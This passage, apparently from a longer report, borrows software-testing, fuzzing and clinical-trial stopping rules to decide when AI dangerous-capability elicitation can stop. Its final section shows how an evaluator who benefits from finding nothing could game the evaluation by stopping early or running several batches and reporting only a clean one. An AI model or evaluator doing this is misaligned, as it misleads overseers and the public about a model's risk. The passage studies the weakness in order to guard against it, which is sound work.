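Suppose a program has 100 faults and b is 0.05 a week. A fix costs $1,000 before release and $10,000 after, and a week of testing costs $5,000. The expression in square brackets is 9, so testing ends after about 44 weeks, with 11 faults left. The total cost is about $420,000, compared with $1 million for releasing the program untested.

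The team knowingly ships 11 faults because finding them would cost more than it saves. The number left at release is c3/[b(c2 − c1)], which doesn't depend on how many faults there were at the start. The hypothetical evaluator's break-even risk, c/(dL), has the same form and doesn't depend on her prior either. In both cases, higher stakes lengthen testing only modestly. If each early fix saved ten times as much, the team would test for 90 weeks instead of 44 and ship about one fault.

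### An unknown number of faults

Okumoto and Goel's formula requires the team to know *a*, the number of faults at the start, which testers usually don't know. Dalal and Mallows removed that requirement in 1988. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains that they treated testing as a series of decisions and looked for the stopping rule with the lowest expected loss.

The team learns about the total from the faults it has found so far. If it expects to have found a share 1 − e^(−bt) of all faults by week t, it can divide the number found by that share to estimate the total. When the program has many faults and all are equally easy to find, the rule is to stop as soon as the number found is no more than

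[c3/(b(c2 − c1))] × (e^(bt) − 1)

With the numbers above, the team stops when it estimates that about 11 faults remain. It stops at week 30 if it has found fewer than 39 faults by then, and at week 40 if it has found fewer than 71. A program that turns out to have 50 faults gets about 30 weeks of testing, and one with 200 gets about 58.

This rule still requires the team to know b. The exact version assumes that the team knows the distribution of the fault-finding rate, and Dalal and Mallows (1990) extended the approach to cases where it doesn't. In *Buying with Exact Confidence* (1992) they argued that testers typically know how long faults take to appear, because testing is an ongoing activity. A company that has shipped twenty similar programs can consult its records. An evaluator has no comparable record of how many rounds it took to find each dangerous capability in earlier models, and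 any such record would omit the capabilities that every team missed.

The rule also requires the team to have found some faults. If it has found none, it will estimate the total as zero, whether it has tested for an hour or a year. Dalal and Mallows's full method avoids this by starting from past experience, much as the evaluator starts from a prior. But an evaluator with a null result has no faults to count either, so the part of the method that updates the estimate from the count doesn't help her.

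### Two curves that fit the same data

In Goel and Okumoto's model the number of faults found can never exceed a. Musa and Okumoto proposed a model in 1984 that has no ceiling. The expected number found by week t is

(1/θ) ln(1 + λθt)

where λ is the rate at which the team finds faults at the start and θ sets how quickly that rate falls. Each fix lowers the rate by the same percentage, whereas in Goel and Okumoto's model each fix lowers it by the same amount. The logarithmic version suits a program in which testers find the common faults early and then have to look for ever rarer ones.

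The choice between the models matters a great deal, but early data may not show which one is right. For the first 20 weeks, Goel and Okumoto's model with a = 100 and b = 0.05 predicts almost the same fault counts as a logarithmic model with λ = 5.5 and θ = 0.0162.

| Week | Faults found, ceiling of 100 | Faults found, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 23 |
| 10 | 39 | 39 |
| 15 | 53 | 52 |
| 20 | 63 | 63 |
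| 44 | 89 | 98 |
| 100 | 99 | 142 |
| 200 | 100 | 181 |

The curves never differ by more than one fault in the first 20 weeks, while chance alone could easily move the count at week 20 by eight. Yet if faults the team misses will surface after release, it would stop at week 44 if it believed the first curve and at about week 100 if it believed the second. At week 100, the second curve still predicts another 40 faults over the next 100 weeks.

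An evaluator who fits a curve to her best scores has the same difficulty. A curve with a ceiling will always produce an estimate of the model's limit, because the formula contains one. AISI found that success on hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, which is a reason to try a curve without a ceiling as well.

Testers have had mixed results with such curves. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment. As the programmers removed faults from one program, its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% with one fault removed to 0.08% with six removed. A straight line seems to fit the logarithms of these rates well, with a correlation of −0.91. But the line implies that each fix cuts the failure rate by about three quarters, and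 the last three fixes cut it by only about a third each. Anyone who used the line to predict the effect of the next few fixes would probably have been too optimistic.

Regulators have been cautious too. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a safety standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the defect detection rate, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

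### The chance that the next input shows something new

Fuzzing produces far more data than ordinary testing. A fuzzer is a program that generates millions of partly random inputs, runs another program on each one, and checks for crashes. Fuzzers rarely stop by themselves, so the person running one has to decide when to stop it.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed when sampling insects in a forest. Each input to a program is like an insect, and each kind of program behaviour is like a species. Böhme's main example sorts inputs by the path they take through the program's code and whether they crash it.

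The central tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If a fuzzer has run n inputs and has seen f1 kinds of behaviour exactly once, the chance that the next input shows a new kind is about

f1 / n

The reason is that any of the n inputs could have come last, and it would then have shown something new only if no other input had shown the same behaviour. That is true of exactly f1 of the n inputs, so if the next input comes from the same source as the others, its chance of showing something new is about f1/n.

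Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, for a week on a library that reads image files. It found no crashes.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input shows a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

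A patience rule based on the time since the last discovery would have favoured stopping after 12 hours and continuing after 24, even though new paths were arriving about ten times as fast at 12 hours. Böhme found that the time since the last discovery could change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds, while the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the whole record, changed smoothly.

The same number is also an upper limit on the residual risk, meaning the chance that the next input reveals a fault when none has appeared so far. A crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. After 24 hours, the chance that the next input would crash the library was at most about one in 1.3 million. That limit applies to one input, and an attacker can run far more. Running the same fuzzer for another day could be expected to find up to about 95 new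 paths, any of which might contain a crash.

Böhme also estimated the total number of paths, taking the number still to find as about f1²/(2 × f2), where f2 is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. This formula gave about 1,400 remaining paths after 12 hours and about 110 after 24. By the end of the week, AFL had found about 450 more paths than it had after 12 hours, and about 300 more than after 24. The first estimate was therefore about three times too high and the second about three times too low. The estimates showed that the search was slowing down, but they were too rough to establish that only a hundred paths remained.

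An evaluator could apply the Good–Turing estimate to repeated runs of one set-up. In an invented example, a model fails a simulated attack 40 times, and the evaluator sorts the runs by the main line of attack the model tried. If 12 lines of attack appear only once, the next run has about a 30% chance of trying something new, and more runs are probably worthwhile. If only one does, the chance is 2.5%, and the money would be better spent on a new set-up.

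The 2.5% is a best estimate, so she shouldn't treat it as proof that the model would succeed less often than that. For the same 40 failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 7%. The estimate also depends on how finely she sorts the runs. If she recognised only "success" and "failure", no kind would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero.

### Searches that learn from what they find

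The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones. AFL and most other modern fuzzers deliberately break this assumption by keeping each input that reaches new code and generating variations on it. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that the chance of discovering any particular fault grows as these inputs accumulate. The earlier results therefore come from a weaker search than the one now running.

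In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for greybox fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below her limit might have to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk falls below it. The paper also proposed new estimators that allow for this bias. The bias shrinks as a campaign goes on, because the fuzzer makes fewer discoveries that change its behaviour.

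Böhme's forecasts of how much of the image library's code the fuzzer would cover illustrate the bias. Eight of 11 forecasts were within about one percentage point of the result. The worst was made ten minutes into the campaign, when the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the code. It predicted 71.7% coverage at 15 minutes, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. The fuzzer had found a way into a part of the program that it could not reach before, and the earlier counts gave no sign that this would happen.

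Elicitation is an extreme case of adaptive search. An evaluator who reads the records of failed runs and improves the scaffold changes what the next run can do, sometimes suddenly, as the new scaffold did for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow tasks. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore defensible for fresh, identical runs of one set-up, but it probably understates the chance of a discovery if the evaluator pools results across rounds of improvement.

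The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, studied tests in which a single input covers many pieces of code. In their invented example, the hundredth input enters a rarely visited part of a program and touches about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces touched by only one input jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that by the 100 inputs gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They recommend counting inputs instead of pieces of code. Three of the 100 inputs touched something that no other input touched, so the estimate is 3%.

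On eight real programs, this method's typical error was a fifth of the older estimate's. A tester using the older estimate would have wasted about seven times as much time before stopping. An agent's runs need to be counted the same way. If a model breaks into a new machine and then does fifty things it has never done before, the evaluator should count one new run.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe a simple policy of ending a fuzzing campaign when the rate of discovery drops below a fixed value, such as ten new branches of code per 15 minutes. If an evaluator decides beforehand what counts as a new kind of behaviour, she could adopt a similar policy for repeated runs, and an outsider could check whether she followed it.

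### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Butler and Finelli considered a control system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years, and one failure would be too few to measure the rate.

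Reliability growth models do not solve the problem, because the last faults found are the rarest. For the program with six faults removed, Butler and Finelli extended the straight line until it predicted an acceptable failure rate, which would require removing 23 faults. The last would show up about once in 100 trillion inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the six programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These calculations assume that the line holds far beyond the data, which nobody could check without doing the testing.

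Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Suppose that a system has run for t hours without failing, and that a tester who started with no idea of its failure rate treated every rate as equally likely. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is then

t / (t + s)

A tester who has run software for a year without failures can be only 50% confident that it will run for another year without one. To be 99.9% confident of the next ten hours, she needs about 10,000 hours without failure. To bring the chance of failure in those ten hours down to one in a billion, she needs about ten billion. She can be more confident than this only if she has other strong reasons to trust the system.

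Developers can combine several safeguards of modest reliability, but the safeguards may not fail independently. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, that happens about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can test for independence at such low rates, and that the evidence at higher rates is against it. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The experiment supports the earlier point that two teams of evaluators may overlook the same set-up.

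Testing can support more modest claims. In one case, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that at 95% confidence. The requirement was fairly modest because the reactor had other lines of defence, including a simpler backup system that used no software. A developer can similarly require less assurance from a null result if its safeguards, monitoring and security would limit the harm from a missed capability. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically, and an evaluator's claims should be no stronger.

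### One capability instead of many faults

Okumoto and Goel's formula works surprisingly well on the evaluator's problem. She replaces a with her prior of 10%, the saving per fault with L, and the weekly cost with c. A detection probability of 30% per round corresponds to a b of 0.357. The formula then gives

T = (1/0.357) ln[0.1 × 0.357 × 50,000,000/50,000] = 10.0 rounds

which matches the ten rounds that she calculated earlier. The two problems share the same economics, but they carry very different risks.

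The software team ships about 11 faults, which cost about $100,000 more to fix than they would have before release. Chance might move that figure by about $30,000 either way. The evaluator's remaining expected loss is not much larger, at $141,000, but it consists of a 0.3% chance of losing $50 million. A company that releases many programs can rely on its losses averaging out, but a developer may miss only one serious capability in its history, and that miss would cost far more than the average.

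The team also finds out if its assumptions are wrong. If b were half the assumed value, the team would find about 22 faults in the first ten weeks instead of 39, with 34 weeks left to adjust its plan. The evaluator gets no such warning, because a row of failures looks the same whether the capability is absent or her method is poor. This is the main reason a formula that works for software gives her less assurance, even when it produces the same number.

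Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997) distinguish testing to find faults from testing to judge whether software is reliable enough for its purpose. For the second aim, testers choose inputs that resemble ordinary use, so a fault that almost nobody encounters hardly counts. Musa and Ackerman (1989) recommend this approach in *Quantifying Software Validation*. Someone evaluating an AI model can't discount rare inputs in this way, because attackers look for them.

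Böhme stresses that the statistical claims cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. Likewise, an evaluator's estimate doesn't cover scaffolds that nobody has built.

Growth models are more useful when the evaluator has many successes to count. Suppose she has a suite of 200 hacking tasks, and over 20 rounds the number the AI model can solve has grown to 63, along the curves in the table above. The developer requires stronger safeguards once the model solves 120. The curve with a ceiling predicts 99 solved tasks after 100 rounds, and the curve without one predicts 142. The first 20 rounds give her no reason to prefer either curve, so the developer should use the higher one to set its safety margin.

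## What can be borrowed from trials that are stopped for futility?

A clinical trial is stopped for futility when someone judges, partway through, that the remaining patients almost certainly couldn't change the result. Statisticians usually write the stopping rule before the first patient enrols, as a numerical threshold that a committee can check on a planned date. An evaluator could adopt this form of rule fairly easily, but choosing the threshold is harder.

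### Why trials stop early

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or to a placebo or the usual care. An interim analysis examines the results while the trial is still running. Normally only an independent committee sees them, because doctors and patients who learned of weak early results might drop out or follow the treatment less carefully. The committee can recommend stopping if the treatment clearly works or clearly does harm. It can also recommend stopping for futility, when the trial is unlikely to show a benefit. This spares patients a treatment that probably doesn't help and frees the money for a better one.

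Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, say a committee should first ask whether a null result is likely and, separately, whether it would still mean anything. A COVID-19 trial of drugs that prevent blood clots illustrates the second question. The investigators expected 4% to 8% of untreated patients to die, have a clot or suffer another serious event, but only five of the 558 patients who started treatment did, across all four groups. A null result would have shown nothing about the drugs, because there were too few events to compare. By contrast, a trial of an HIV vaccine in about 5,400 people estimated its efficacy at 6%. That null result was informative because the trial could have detected a useful vaccine.

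### Stopping on the evidence so far

These rules descend from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The tester names two hypotheses and, after every observation, updates their likelihood ratio, the quantity that Kaur uses to weigh clean results. She stops when the ratio rises above (1 − β)/α or falls below β/(1 − α), where α and β are the chances she will accept of a false positive and a false negative, respectively.

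Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a set-up succeeds 30% of the time or only 5%, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. After each attempt she updates the likelihood ratio of the 30% rate to the 5% rate, and she stops for futility if it falls to 0.053. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, so ten straight failures end the test. One early success multiplies it by six, and she would then need 16 failures in total to reach the lower limit.

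Trials rarely work this way, because each patient's result may take months to arrive. Instead, they use a few scheduled looks at the data, with stricter limits because each extra look adds a chance of error.

### Stopping on a forecast

In 1982 Lan, Simon and Halperin proposed a rule based on the trial's likely ending. Conditional power is the probability that the trial will finish with a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. Let t be the fraction of the data already collected and z the current test statistic, which is the observed benefit divided by its standard error. The trial succeeds if the final statistic exceeds 1.96. If θ is the average final statistic that the assumed effect would produce, then

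conditional power = Φ([z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96] / √(1 − t))

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. The term z√t is what the existing data contribute to the final statistic, θ(1 − t) is what the remaining data should add on average, and √(1 − t) measures how much that addition could vary by chance.

A hypothetical trial is halfway through and has a test statistic of 0.5. Its designers gave it a 90% chance of detecting the effect they hoped for, so θ is 3.24 if that effect is real. The data so far contribute 0.35 to the final statistic.

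| Assumption about the remaining patients | Expected final statistic | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | 0.35 | 1% |
| The current trend continues | 0.71 | 4% |
| Half the designed effect | 1.16 | 13% |
| The designed effect | 1.97 | 51% |

A typical boundary is 20%, so the trial should stop if the committee extends the current trend but continue if it assumes the designed effect, even though the data are the same.

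Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend basing the main calculation of conditional power on the effect the trial was designed to detect. Let β be the chance of missing a real effect of that size with no interim looks. Lan, Simon and Halperin proved that if a trial stops whenever conditional power under that assumption falls to Γ or below, this chance rises to at most β/(1 − Γ), because at least a share 1 − Γ of the stopped trials would have failed anyway. With β at 10% and Γ at 20%, the limit is 12.5%, however many interim looks there are. The limit does not hold if the calculation assumes that the current trend will continue. With six equally spaced looks, the chance of missing a real effect then rises from 10% to about 31%.

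The lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 stopped enrolling patients in 2011 because, assuming the current trend continued, its conditional power was 10%, below its boundary of 20%. When the investigators analysed the data a year later, the drug had a statistically significant benefit. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power would have been 62% assuming the effect the trial was designed to detect. Part of the reversal may have come from using the investigators' assessments of disease progression in the interim analysis and a central review in the final one.

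Predictive power averages conditional power over all the effects that are still plausible, weighting each by its probability given the interim results. In the worked case, it is about 11% if the committee starts with no opinion about the effect, and about 31% if it starts with a bell curve for θ centred on the designed effect, with a standard deviation of 1. The method makes the committee's starting opinion explicit, but that opinion can still determine which side of the boundary the trial falls on.

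### Spreading the risk over several looks

A trial with several looks has several chances to stop by mistake. In a beta-spending design, the statistician fixes the total chance of missing a real effect and decides how much of it the trial may use up by each look. One popular family of schedules allows

β(1 − e^(−γt)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

by the time a fraction t of the data is in. With β at 15%, a cautious schedule with γ at −4 uses 0.5% by the first quarter of the trial and 1.8% by halfway. An aggressive one with γ at +2 uses 6.8% and 11%.

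Ortega‐Villa and colleagues work out the boundaries for a trial with four looks. At the first look, the cautious schedule allows stopping only if the test statistic is below −1.06, meaning that patients on the drug are doing noticeably worse than the others. The aggressive schedule allows stopping below 0.28, even if the drug shows a slight benefit. To keep the same overall power, a trial on the aggressive schedule must plan for about 34% more patients.

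Another proposal is to wait to consider stopping for futility until there is enough data that an observed benefit of zero would rule out the effect the trial was designed to detect. A trial with 90% power reaches that point after collecting about 37% of its data.

Futility boundaries can be binding or non-binding. A trial that crosses a binding boundary must stop, which lets the statistician make the final test for success slightly easier. If the committee continued the trial anyway, it would raise the chance of approving a useless drug. With a non-binding boundary, the final test stays as strict as it would be with no boundary, so the committee can continue without raising that chance.

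The main international guidance on this is ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from the council through which drug regulators agree common standards. It asks sponsors to specify and justify futility rules in advance, and generally recommends non-binding ones, because the decision to stop often depends on safety and other results besides the main outcome. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies praised the draft overall but objected to having to justify their use of adaptive designs, the broader category that includes early stopping. ICH had not finalised E20 by its assembly in June 2026; the only final guideline in Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* is a different one.

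### The aducanumab trials

The best-known dispute over a futility rule concerns aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) reports on two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 3,285 patients in total. Each compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo. The main outcome was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of cognitive and everyday decline.

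The futility rule applied once enough time had passed for about half the patients to finish. The trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20% for every dose in both trials. To forecast the remaining patients' results, the statisticians used the average effect across the two trials, assuming that identical trials would show similar effects.

By the data cut-off in December 2018, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) gives the resulting conditional power for the high dose as 12% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE. The independent committee recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials in March 2019.

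Biogen then analysed everything collected before the announcement, about 65% more observations than the futility analysis had used. High-dose patients in EMERGE had declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a statistically significant 22% reduction (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE they had declined 2% more, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the statisticians forecast each trial from its own results, conditional power at the interim analysis rose to 59% for EMERGE and stayed at 0% for ENGAGE, so the programme should have continued under its own criteria.

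Budd Haeberlein and colleagues identify two false assumptions, that the trials would show similar effects and that the effect would stay the same over time. Partway through, Biogen had raised the target dose from 6 to 10 milligrams per kilogram for carriers of a common genetic risk factor, who made up about two thirds of the patients. EMERGE had enrolled more slowly, so more of its patients came under the higher target. The forecast therefore relied too heavily on patients who had received less of the drug.

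Gallo and Roychoudhury calculated how risky the rule was. They considered trials with 90% power and one look halfway through.

| How the committee forecasts the remaining results | Chance that a trial of an effective drug crosses the 20% boundary |
|---|---|
| From that trial alone | 9.2% |
| From two trials pooled, both with the designed effect | 4.6% |
| From two trials pooled, the other with no effect | 17% |

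Pooling halves the risk if the trials really are alike and nearly doubles it if one of them shows no effect.

In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration told Biogen that it would have been more appropriate not to declare futility. The agency's reviewers later disagreed about the data. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* reports that the clinical review called the effect in EMERGE robust, while the statistical review raised concerns about the trial's design and data quality. In November 2020 the agency's outside advisers rejected the evidence, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. The agency still granted accelerated approval in June 2021, and Endpoints News's *'Biased and misleading'* reports that its own statisticians dissented. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the follow-up trial meant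 to confirm a benefit.

It remains unclear whether the decision to stop misjudged the drug, because ENGAGE failed and EMERGE may have been a lucky result. Stopping was still a mistake as a way of gathering evidence, because two finished trials would probably have settled more than two unfinished ones. Gallo and Roychoudhury still defend futility rules in general. They recommend setting the boundary cautiously and treating it as a prompt to examine the data more closely. They also point out that a committee that overrides it can continue to a later interim analysis without committing to the whole trial.

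### A futility plan for elicitation

The template has four parts, and the hypothetical evaluator could write all of them into her test plan.

| Part | In a trial | In elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Planned budget | A fixed number of patients | 20 rounds at $50,000 each |
| Scheduled looks | For example, at the halfway point | After 5, 10 and 15 rounds |
| Forecast | Chance of a significant benefit by the end | Chance that further rounds reveal the threshold capability |
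| Boundary | Often 20% | Set before the first round |

The usual rule stops a trial when its chance of a positive result falls below 20%. This rule would stop the evaluator before her first round, because her prior is 10% and even a perfect search would have only a 10% chance of revealing the capability. If she follows Lan, Simon and Halperin and assumes the effect she is looking for is real, the rule would never have her stop. With a 30% chance of detection per round, a model that has the capability would reveal it within the next five rounds 83% of the time, whether she has already failed five times or fifteen.

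She can set a stopping boundary from the costs. Five rounds cost $250,000 and finding the capability saves $50 million, so the next five rounds are worth running if their chance of success is at least 0.5%.

| Failed rounds at the look | Chance that the model has the capability | Chance that the next five rounds reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.26% |
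| 15 | 0.05% | 0.04% |

She continues at the first look and stops at the second, after ten rounds, as she did when she weighed each round separately. The boundary is 40 times lower than the one in the aducanumab trials. If the loss were $500 million, the boundary would be 0.05%, 400 times lower than in those trials, and she would continue to the look at 15 rounds.

Trials commonly accept a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real effect. Her ten rounds of elicitation would miss a capable model 2.8% of the time, and the 17 rounds that a $500 million loss justified would miss it about 0.2% of the time. The gap reflects the different harms from stopping wrongly. Stopping a trial by mistake denies patients a drug that might have helped them, though a sponsor can sometimes run another trial. If elicitation stops by mistake, a dangerous model may be released with ordinary safeguards.

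The difference also changes what "non-binding" should mean. Drug regulators worry most about approving a useless drug, and stopping a trial for futility can't cause that, so they can let the sponsor ignore the boundary. In elicitation, stopping too early can hurt the public, so an evaluator should be free to continue past her boundary but not to stop before she reaches it. Continuing can't give the model an ability it lacks, though she would have to check any late success for cheating.

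### When she can see partial progress

So far the plan only puts the cost calculation in a form that outsiders can check. It could do more if her results showed how close the model was to succeeding, as a trial's test statistic shows how close the trial is to a positive result.

In the suite of 200 hacking tasks, the model had solved 63 after 20 rounds, and stronger safeguards are required at 120. Suppose the plan allows 100 rounds. The curves with and without a ceiling fit the first 20 rounds equally well, but the chance of reaching 120 by the end is well under 1% if the number solved follows the curve with a ceiling and over 99% if it follows the other. The choice of assumption changes the forecast more here than in the worked trial, where it moved it from 4% to 51%.

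The argument for forecasting from the designed effect applies here too. Investigators running a trial assume the effect they would most regret missing, which for an evaluator is the curve without a ceiling. She should stop only if even that curve falls short of the threshold. If safeguards were required at 180 tasks instead of 120, the chance of getting there would be well under 1% on both curves, and she could stop without knowing which was right, as long as the remaining rounds were of the same kind as the first 20.

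Beta-spending, which spreads the allowed chance of a miss across interim checks, is harder to transfer. Suppose an evaluator plans ten rounds, accepts the resulting 2.8% chance of a miss, and adopts a cautious schedule that allows only a 0.33% chance of a miss by the fifth round. Five straight failures would not justify stopping then, because a capable model would produce them 17% of the time. She would need a partial score so low that fewer than one capable model in 300 would get it. By the rule of three, she would need about 900 positive controls, all scoring higher, to establish that. Nobody has 900 such models, so stopping halfway would have to rest on something other than measured error rates.

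### When the method changes halfway

A trial's forecast assumes that later patients will receive the same treatment as earlier ones. A change in dose broke that assumption in the aducanumab trials. Elicitation also breaks it, because each round is meant to try something different.

Suppose the evaluator plans ten rounds of prompting followed by fine-tuning. If the model has the capability, each round of prompting has a 5% chance of revealing it, and fine-tuning has a 45% chance. All ten rounds fail, which lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 10% to about 6%. If she extends the trend from prompting, she will value the next attempt at about $156,000. But fine-tuning is worth about $1.4 million and costs $150,000. If she had tracked a score, ten flat rounds of prompting would have lowered the forecast further, even though they are not evidence about how well fine-tuning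 works.

Pooling methods creates the same problem as pooling two unlike trials. If a new scaffold is making steady progress while prompting makes none, an average of the two will hide the one that might succeed. She should forecast each method separately and schedule a look at the end of each method instead of after a fixed number of rounds. She should not apply a futility boundary until every major method in the plan has had its share of the budget, much as some statisticians would wait for 37% of a trial's data before considering futility.

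### Stopping because the test cannot work

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues' second question is whether a null result would mean anything, and evaluators need to answer it separately in elicitation. The investigators in the COVID-19 trial could stop safely without an answer, because a drug that has failed to show a benefit normally stays unapproved. Stopping elicitation without one is riskier, because developers normally release a model that has failed to show a capability.

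Suppose the evaluator's scaffold keeps crashing, and a positive control shows that each round had only a 2% chance of revealing the capability if it was there. Ten failures then lower the probability that the model has the capability from 10% to 8.3%. More rounds with that scaffold would be futile, but the expected loss from releasing the model with ordinary safeguards is still about $4.2 million. Stronger safeguards would waste $3 million if the model didn't need them, which is about $2.8 million on average, so the developer should apply them if the evaluator can't repair the scaffold. After ten failures with a method that worked 30% of the time, the expected loss was only about $156,000, and ordinary safeguards were the better choice. The evaluator's plan should therefore distinguish futility stops after a search that probably would have found the capability from those after a search that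 probably wouldn't have. The model should ship as if it had passed only in the first case.

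## What if the evaluator benefits from finding nothing?

The hypothetical evaluator has so far wanted to find the capability if the model has it. Now suppose she works for the developer, which would bear only $1 million of the $50 million loss from a missed capability. Its safety framework requires it to add the $3 million of safeguards if she finds the capability. (The share and the requirement are invented, like the rest of the example.) One round has a 3% chance of finding the capability, and finding it would leave the developer $2 million worse off. Each round therefore costs the developer an average of $60,000, on top of the $50,000 it spends on the work. For the developer and the public together, the same round is worth about $1.4 million.

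Information normally can't hurt a decision maker because she can ignore it, but this developer's framework requires it to respond. The more reliably a developer keeps such promises, the more reason it has to avoid discovering anything that would trigger them. The evaluator can serve that interest without lying, by stopping before it finds the capability.

### Stopping when the result looks right

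Optional stopping means looking at the results so far and then deciding whether to collect more. Suppose a researcher tests a useless drug for a benefit at the 5% level. One test at the end gives a false positive 5% of the time. If she tests five times as the data accumulate and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate rises to about 14%, according to *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969). Five tests on separate data would give 23%, but the rate is lower here because the tests share much of their data. Ten tests give nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten tests brings the overall rate back to 5%.

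That researcher wants a positive result and keeps going until she gets one. An evaluator who wants a null result can't do the same if she keeps a complete record, because later failures don't erase a success. She could stop before she gets a success, but an honest report would show how short the search was. For example, three failures in three runs leave a 95% upper bound of 63% on the success rate.

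Discarding runs works much better. If a model succeeds in 10% of runs, a batch of ten runs will contain no successes 35% of the time. An evaluator who runs up to five batches and reports only the first with no successes will have such a batch to report 88% of the time.

| Batches she is willing to run | 10 runs each, success rate 10% | 10 runs each, success rate 30% | 29 runs each, success rate 10% |
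|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 3% | 5% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% | 9% |
| 5 | 88% | 13% | 21% |
| 10 | 99% | 25% | 38% |

An evaluator who benefits from finding nothing can run several batches of attempts and report only a clean one. Larger batches make this harder. A batch of 29 attempts with no successes should rule out a success rate of 10% at 95% confidence, but if she runs five batches of that size and reports any clean one, the chance of wrongly ruling out that rate rises from 5% to 21%. Long agent tasks are the most vulnerable, because evaluators can rarely run batches that large.

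### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

Statisticians have argued since the 1950s about whether a reader needs to know the stopping rule. Suppose two evaluators each report 19 failures followed by one success. One planned exactly 20 runs, and the other planned to continue until the first success. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would go wrong if repeated many times, so the plan matters to them. For the same record, they would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 21.6% for the first evaluator and 14.6% for the second.

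A Bayesian gives both the same answer. If the success rate is p, the sequence of results has probability p(1 − p)^19 under either plan. The plan determines only whether the evaluator stops at that point. That doesn't depend on p, so it cancels out when the Bayesian compares values of p. With a uniform prior, she is 95% sure in both cases that the success rate is below 20.7%.

Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963) that even if a researcher keeps collecting data until they meet a criterion they are bound to meet eventually, the import of the data is "exactly the same" as if she had fixed the number of observations beforehand. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) credits the idea to the statistician George Barnard, who probably first formulated it in the late 1940s.

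Peter Armitage gave the frequentist reply at a discussion in 1959, recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He agreed that likelihood ratios don't depend on the stopping rule, but counted this against Bayesian methods. He argued that if someone keeps collecting data until the results depart far enough from a hypothesis, a reader who doesn't know this will be misled. Barnard had changed his mind by then.

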